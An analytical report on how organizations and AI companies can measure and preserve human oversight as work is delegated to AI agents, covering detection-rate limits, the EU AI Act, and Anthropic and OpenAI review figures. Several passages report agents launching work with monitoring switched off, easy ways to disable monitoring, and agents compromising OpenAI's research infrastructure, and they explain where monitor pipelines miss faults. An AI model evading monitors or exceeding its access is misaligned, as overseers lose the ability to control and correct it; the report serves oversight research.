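Organizations should also set rules for changing a limit before anyone wants to change it. The tax office could forbid lowering the limit while its detection rate is below the action level, when managers have most to gain from lowering it. It could also require the keeper's consent and a six-month delay before a lower limit takes effect, while letting a stricter limit apply at once. A determined director could still weaken the limit, but would have to do it openly.

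Finally, the office should review the total change before each new delegation. Managers would list every delegation since the baseline year and state the original detection rate, the present rate and the rate expected after the new delegation. Suppose the rate is 86% and a trial suggests that the new delegation would lower it by three points. The resulting 83% would be too low under the office's rule, even though the loss is acceptable compared with last year. Managers would therefore have to raise the rate first, perhaps by giving reviewers more time. Trials are short and their results uncertain, so the office would measure the rate again after the delegation.

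### Minimum participation and the EU's oversight duty

A limit can apply to people's power to decide as well as to their ability to detect errors. For example, Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. They say the minimum should depend on what makes decisions legitimate and reversible in each area, so they do not propose one number for all of them. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the makeup of coalitions to their measures of AI risk.

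A fixed minimum number of people may not preserve a human majority if a panel grows. For example, if a five-member grant panel must include at least three people, those three can outvote the two AI members. If the panel then adds two AI systems, it still meets the minimum, but the three people now need an AI vote to win. A better rule would require that the human members can decide any question if they all agree. This would not ensure that they exercise independent judgment, so the panel would still need tests of whether they notice flawed proposals.

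According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this minimum for police, border and asylum authorities.

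The duty does not yet apply. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The first group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and its original date was 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The date was moved partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

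Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require a comparison with earlier years. If the tax office's system counted as high-risk, its detection rate could fall from 90% to 74% without breaching a numerical limit in the article. A court or regulator might still decide that oversight had stopped being effective, but it would have to choose its own threshold. The remaining standards could help by requiring planted-error tests and a record of the first result.

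In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth criticizes the EU AI Act for not addressing whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This is partly mistaken, because the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. But the criticism about attention is sound, because an overseer who was competent and well trained when appointed can still stop looking closely after three years of mostly correct output.

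### Do fixed limits block useful automation?

A fixed limit can force people to do unnecessary checking. If the tax office's AI system improved until only 1% of its drafts were wrong, the office would meet its standard without any review, yet the 75% limit would still apply. Checking can also tire the people who do it. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue, and he concludes that more human oversight is not always better.

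The office can allow for improvement in the AI system by fixing a formula in advance instead of a single number. If it accepts that 1% of assessments will still be wrong after review, the minimum detection rate is 1 − 1%/e, where e is the AI system's error rate. At an error rate of 4% the minimum is 75%, and at 2.5% it is 60%. The keeper would lower the minimum only after independent tests had confirmed the lower error rate.

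At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of zero. The office should therefore set a floor, perhaps 60%, in case an update introduces a kind of error that the tests did not cover. Below an error rate of 2.5%, this floor would require more checking than the formula does, but the extra checking would help the office notice if the system gets worse. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the possible damage, so an office that drafts tax assessments has more reason to do it than one that sorts suggestions for the staff canteen.

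A limit based on the detection rate also allows more automation if an organization invests in oversight. If better search tools raised the tax office's detection rate from 78% to 86%, it could again consider new delegations. Competition from rivals without a limit is a more serious difficulty, as it is for a company that keeps a unit without AI. Fishing fleets that share a stock face the same problem, since another crew may catch the fish that one crew leaves. Governments therefore usually set catch limits for a whole fishery, and a regulator could likewise set a minimum detection rate for every company in an industry.

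## Applying the methods to AI research inside AI companies

A regulator setting a minimum detection rate for AI companies would first have to find out how well people at those companies oversee their AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish dated figures on this oversight, so an outsider can try most of the methods on that data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about delegation

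Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the share of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) that Claude wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, adds the share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" and some figures on review.

| Date | Merged code written by Claude | AI research work that Claude leads | Flagged transcripts that people read |
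|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | Under 1% | – |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | – | – |
| August 2026 | – | 26% | About 50 of 100,000 a week |
| November 2026 | Over 90% | – | – |

The word "leads" comes from a scale of six automation levels proposed by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, people work without AI, and at AL1 and AL2, AI gives limited help. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve its work. At AL5, it works without people.

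Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter improves the training data. At AL3, the researcher tells Claude which filter to program and which comparisons to run, then puts the results together. At AL4, the researcher asks whether the filter helps, and Claude designs the comparison, runs it and reports the answer for approval. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research, and at AL5 in none of the work the company measured.

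IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these shares. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation. Anthropic could check these ratings by asking researchers to rate a few hundred random tasks. If Anthropic applied the July task list to February, it left out any work that people had given up by July, which could distort comparisons over time.

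OpenAI instead compares AI agent time with human labor. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor in mid-August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives 5.7 for November. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the August figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human workday, including agents that run in parallel. It does not mean that agents produced three days' worth of research.

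Agents' total running time still limits how closely people can watch them. Before June, when agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, OpenAI's researchers could have spent more than an hour watching each hour of agent work if they had done nothing else. That fell to about 19 minutes in mid-August and 11 minutes in November, so researchers can no longer follow most agent work as it happens. This does not prove that oversight declined, because an hour of agent work may need only a minute of checking.

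Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How much agent activity people review

The figures on human review are a mixture of what the companies reported and what Apollo calculated from their reports.

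| Figure | Reported or inferred | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 | Reported | Anthropic's most-used internal platform |
| Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | Inferred by Apollo | The same platform |
| People read 0.00005% to 0.0001% of these transcripts | Inferred by Apollo | The same platform |
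| OpenAI escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review | Inferred by Apollo | Most, but not all, settings in which OpenAI uses its models |

Anthropic reports that its monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts. Apollo calculates that if this amounts to 100,000 flags a week, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so 50 transcripts would be at most one in a million.

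However, this share covers only a dedicated safety review. Engineers who direct Claude also read some of its output and decide whether to use it. According to Apollo's summary, people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, and readers could easily take that figure to include this everyday checking. The share of Claude's code that an engineer reads before merging is probably much higher.

The companies can also argue that automated monitoring covers far more than people could. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. At ten seconds per decision, people would have needed 2.8 million hours to review a billion decisions, or a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people.

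Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective analysis of earlier claude.ai incidents, the company found that roughly one in three of the bugs responsible would not have got past this review. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so Claude can catch some that people don't. But the analysis cannot show which reviewer is better, because it includes only bugs that people missed. Anthropic would also need to count the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed.

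Wide coverage is therefore a good reason to use monitors, but it doesn't show how many problems they catch. Like a low override rate, a low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems. Coverage also has gaps. Apollo cites cases in which OpenAI's agents launched work with monitoring switched off, and reports that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring".

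### Which reference points and records are available

The natural reference point for merged code is the period before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude's share of merged code was so small then that the series captures nearly the whole rise. The series on AI-led work starts a year later, but also near zero.

The figures for human review are harder to use because they date from August 2026, when Claude already did large parts of most research tasks. If Anthropic used 50 reviewed transcripts a week as its baseline, it would treat a late stage of delegation as normal. It should report the share of transcripts reviewed as well as the number, because agents' output may grow.

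A functional standard would not require an earlier baseline. If a fault affects one transcript in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected transcript. At 50 a week, that would take more than 11 years. Anthropic's reviewers instead read the highest-priority flags. They may see the fault within days if the monitor detects it, but if it doesn't, reading more flagged transcripts will not help. The reviewers depend on the monitor much as NASA's upper review levels depended on the project engineers.

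Anthropic could reduce this dependence by choosing ten of the 50 transcripts at random. Over a year, these 520 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects about one in 170 transcripts. This check would miss rare faults, but it would not depend on the monitor.

AI companies have better records of their past than most organizations. Software for managing code normally stores the author and date of every change, and often who approved it. If Anthropic has kept messages and documents from July 2023 and July 2025, it could also apply its automation levels to them and report how people worked before Claude Code and shortly after its release.

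By-products of the work, such as requests for help, are also informative. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical help channels. Attendance also fell at sessions where specialists helped researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes this to agents that are good at troubleshooting. Specialists could also hear less about what goes wrong in other teams as a result. An Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, describes small requests for help as creating "a little debt, a little mutual awareness".

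Surveys are less useful as a record because the companies have not asked the same question over time. In August 2025, Anthropic asked staff how much of their work involved Claude. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. In May, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options.

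### Whether any unit works without AI

Neither company's published measurements include a team that works without AI. At Anthropic, less than 10% of research work was below AL3 in August, and that work would make a poor control group. OpenAI notes that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Comparing these tasks with AI-led ones would mostly reflect differences between the tasks.

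On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This showed that OpenAI could stop part of its work, but it did not test whether researchers could continue without agents, as a recovery drill would.

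On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. A fishing ban in one area can similarly send boats to another. A limit on what one model may do should therefore be paired with a measure of how much work AI does in total.

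### Testing the human reviewers

Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent sessions. It found no published test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it had not extensively evaluated its AI-generated summaries or the human review that follows them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

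Anthropic could run such a test on its own reviewers by adapting the method of a study it has already commissioned, in which researchers planted dangerous commands for paid testers to approve or reject. If three of the 50 transcripts each week contained a planted flaw, reviewers would see 82 of them in about 27 weeks. By comparing two such periods, the company could probably detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of planted flaws that reviewers caught.

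A company should also plant flaws earlier in the process, before an AI system filters and summarizes the transcripts. Suppose it plants 100 flaws in its agents' activity. The monitor flags 80, the filter passes on 40, 30 appear in the summaries, and reviewers notice 24. The reviewers would have caught 80% of the flaws that reached them but only 24% of those planted.

### How definitions and comparison periods shift

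Even careful readers of these reports can lose track of what a number refers to. *When AI builds itself* opens by stating that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Its main text gives the same multiple for daily output in the second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024. The choice of baseline matters because output began to climb in 2025. For example, if engineers merged 100 lines a day from 2021 through 2024, 200 in 2025 and 800 in 2026, their 2026 output would be eight times that of 2024 but only 6.7 times the 2021–2025 average.

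Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that eight times almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A blog post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research made a similar point in October 2025, arguing that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity might not double, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

Claude's share of code also depends on which code a company counts. If engineers write 200 of 1,000 merged lines and 50 of 3,000 lines in single-use scripts, and Claude writes the rest, then Claude has written 80% of the merged code but 94% of all the code. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, but a headline in The Decoder about the same publication put Claude's share at over 90%. A reader who compared that headline with the November figure would have seen no change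 since June.

The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI classifies research tasks with the same Epoch AI taxonomy as Anthropic, but Apollo notes that OpenAI publishes how often agents succeed at the tasks, not how independently they work. A company that wanted a usable series would keep its first definition and, whenever it changed a measure, publish the old and new versions side by side.

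### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check some of what a company reports. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

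METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. The estimate draws on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress on that index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

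When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration is clearer when internal models are included, but outsiders normally cannot see them.

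METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR also found that AI mostly helps researchers and does not yet make major contributions to model training by itself.

The size of the speed-up depends on the reference point, as it does for fish stocks. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its past rate. Its actual rate would be twice the past rate but only about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI. The past period also included some AI use, because it covers the first eight months of Claude Code. If AI already made progress 10% faster then, the present rate would be 2.2 times what the past rate would have been without AI.

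This acceleration affects oversight because, if the pace of progress doubles while review hours stay the same, each step forward gets half as many hours of review. Better monitors could make up for the reduced review time, so the acceleration does not measure a loss of control. METR's result is a reason to measure oversight more often, but it cannot replace that measurement.

Readers also cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

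The assessment also did not verify how much computing power went to safety. METR had planned this check, but according to Apollo, it was dropped from the scope partway through. Anthropic's September measurements include how it divides computing power between safety and other research, but IT之家 reports that they cover only one week in July. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so its share does not represent the effort Anthropic puts into it.

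### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company can meet this threshold by either observing or expecting such an acceleration. Its public statements about how close it was to the threshold changed within three months.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Outsiders who read only the public version could tell that the estimate was below two, but not how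 close to two it was.

METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On November 2, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

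Acting on an expectation is sensible because a company that waits until it has clearly observed a dangerous acceleration may have little time left to respond. Fisheries managers set a precautionary level above the limit for the same reason. But if either an expectation or an observation can meet the threshold, later readers get only one date. Anthropic could preserve the November forecast and also report when, or whether, it observes the acceleration. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell whether the forecast was right.

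### What an outsider can establish today

Public evidence shows that delegation to AI has risen steeply. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Different definitions might change these numbers but probably wouldn't reverse the trend.

It is much less clear whether the oversight gap has widened, and the evidence on everyday review is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. This suggests that people are struggling to keep up, but also that work still doesn't go ahead until they have reviewed it. Similarly, Apollo cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A fall to 20% could mean that people were answering faster or that the company had stopped asking them.

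To settle the question, a company would have to publish its reviewers' detection rate on at least two dates, and the defects it later found both in work that people had reviewed and in work they had not. It would also have to list the decisions that only people may make. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but Apollo notes that Anthropic has not said which ones. So far, companies choose what to disclose and when, though a California state agency recommended in November that the law require reports on automation levels.

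Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could run the first planted-error test of Anthropic's reviewers and store the result where Anthropic cannot change it. Claude would already have taken over much of the work by the time of this baseline, so the evaluators should also use code and messages from earlier years to try to reconstruct how people reviewed work then.
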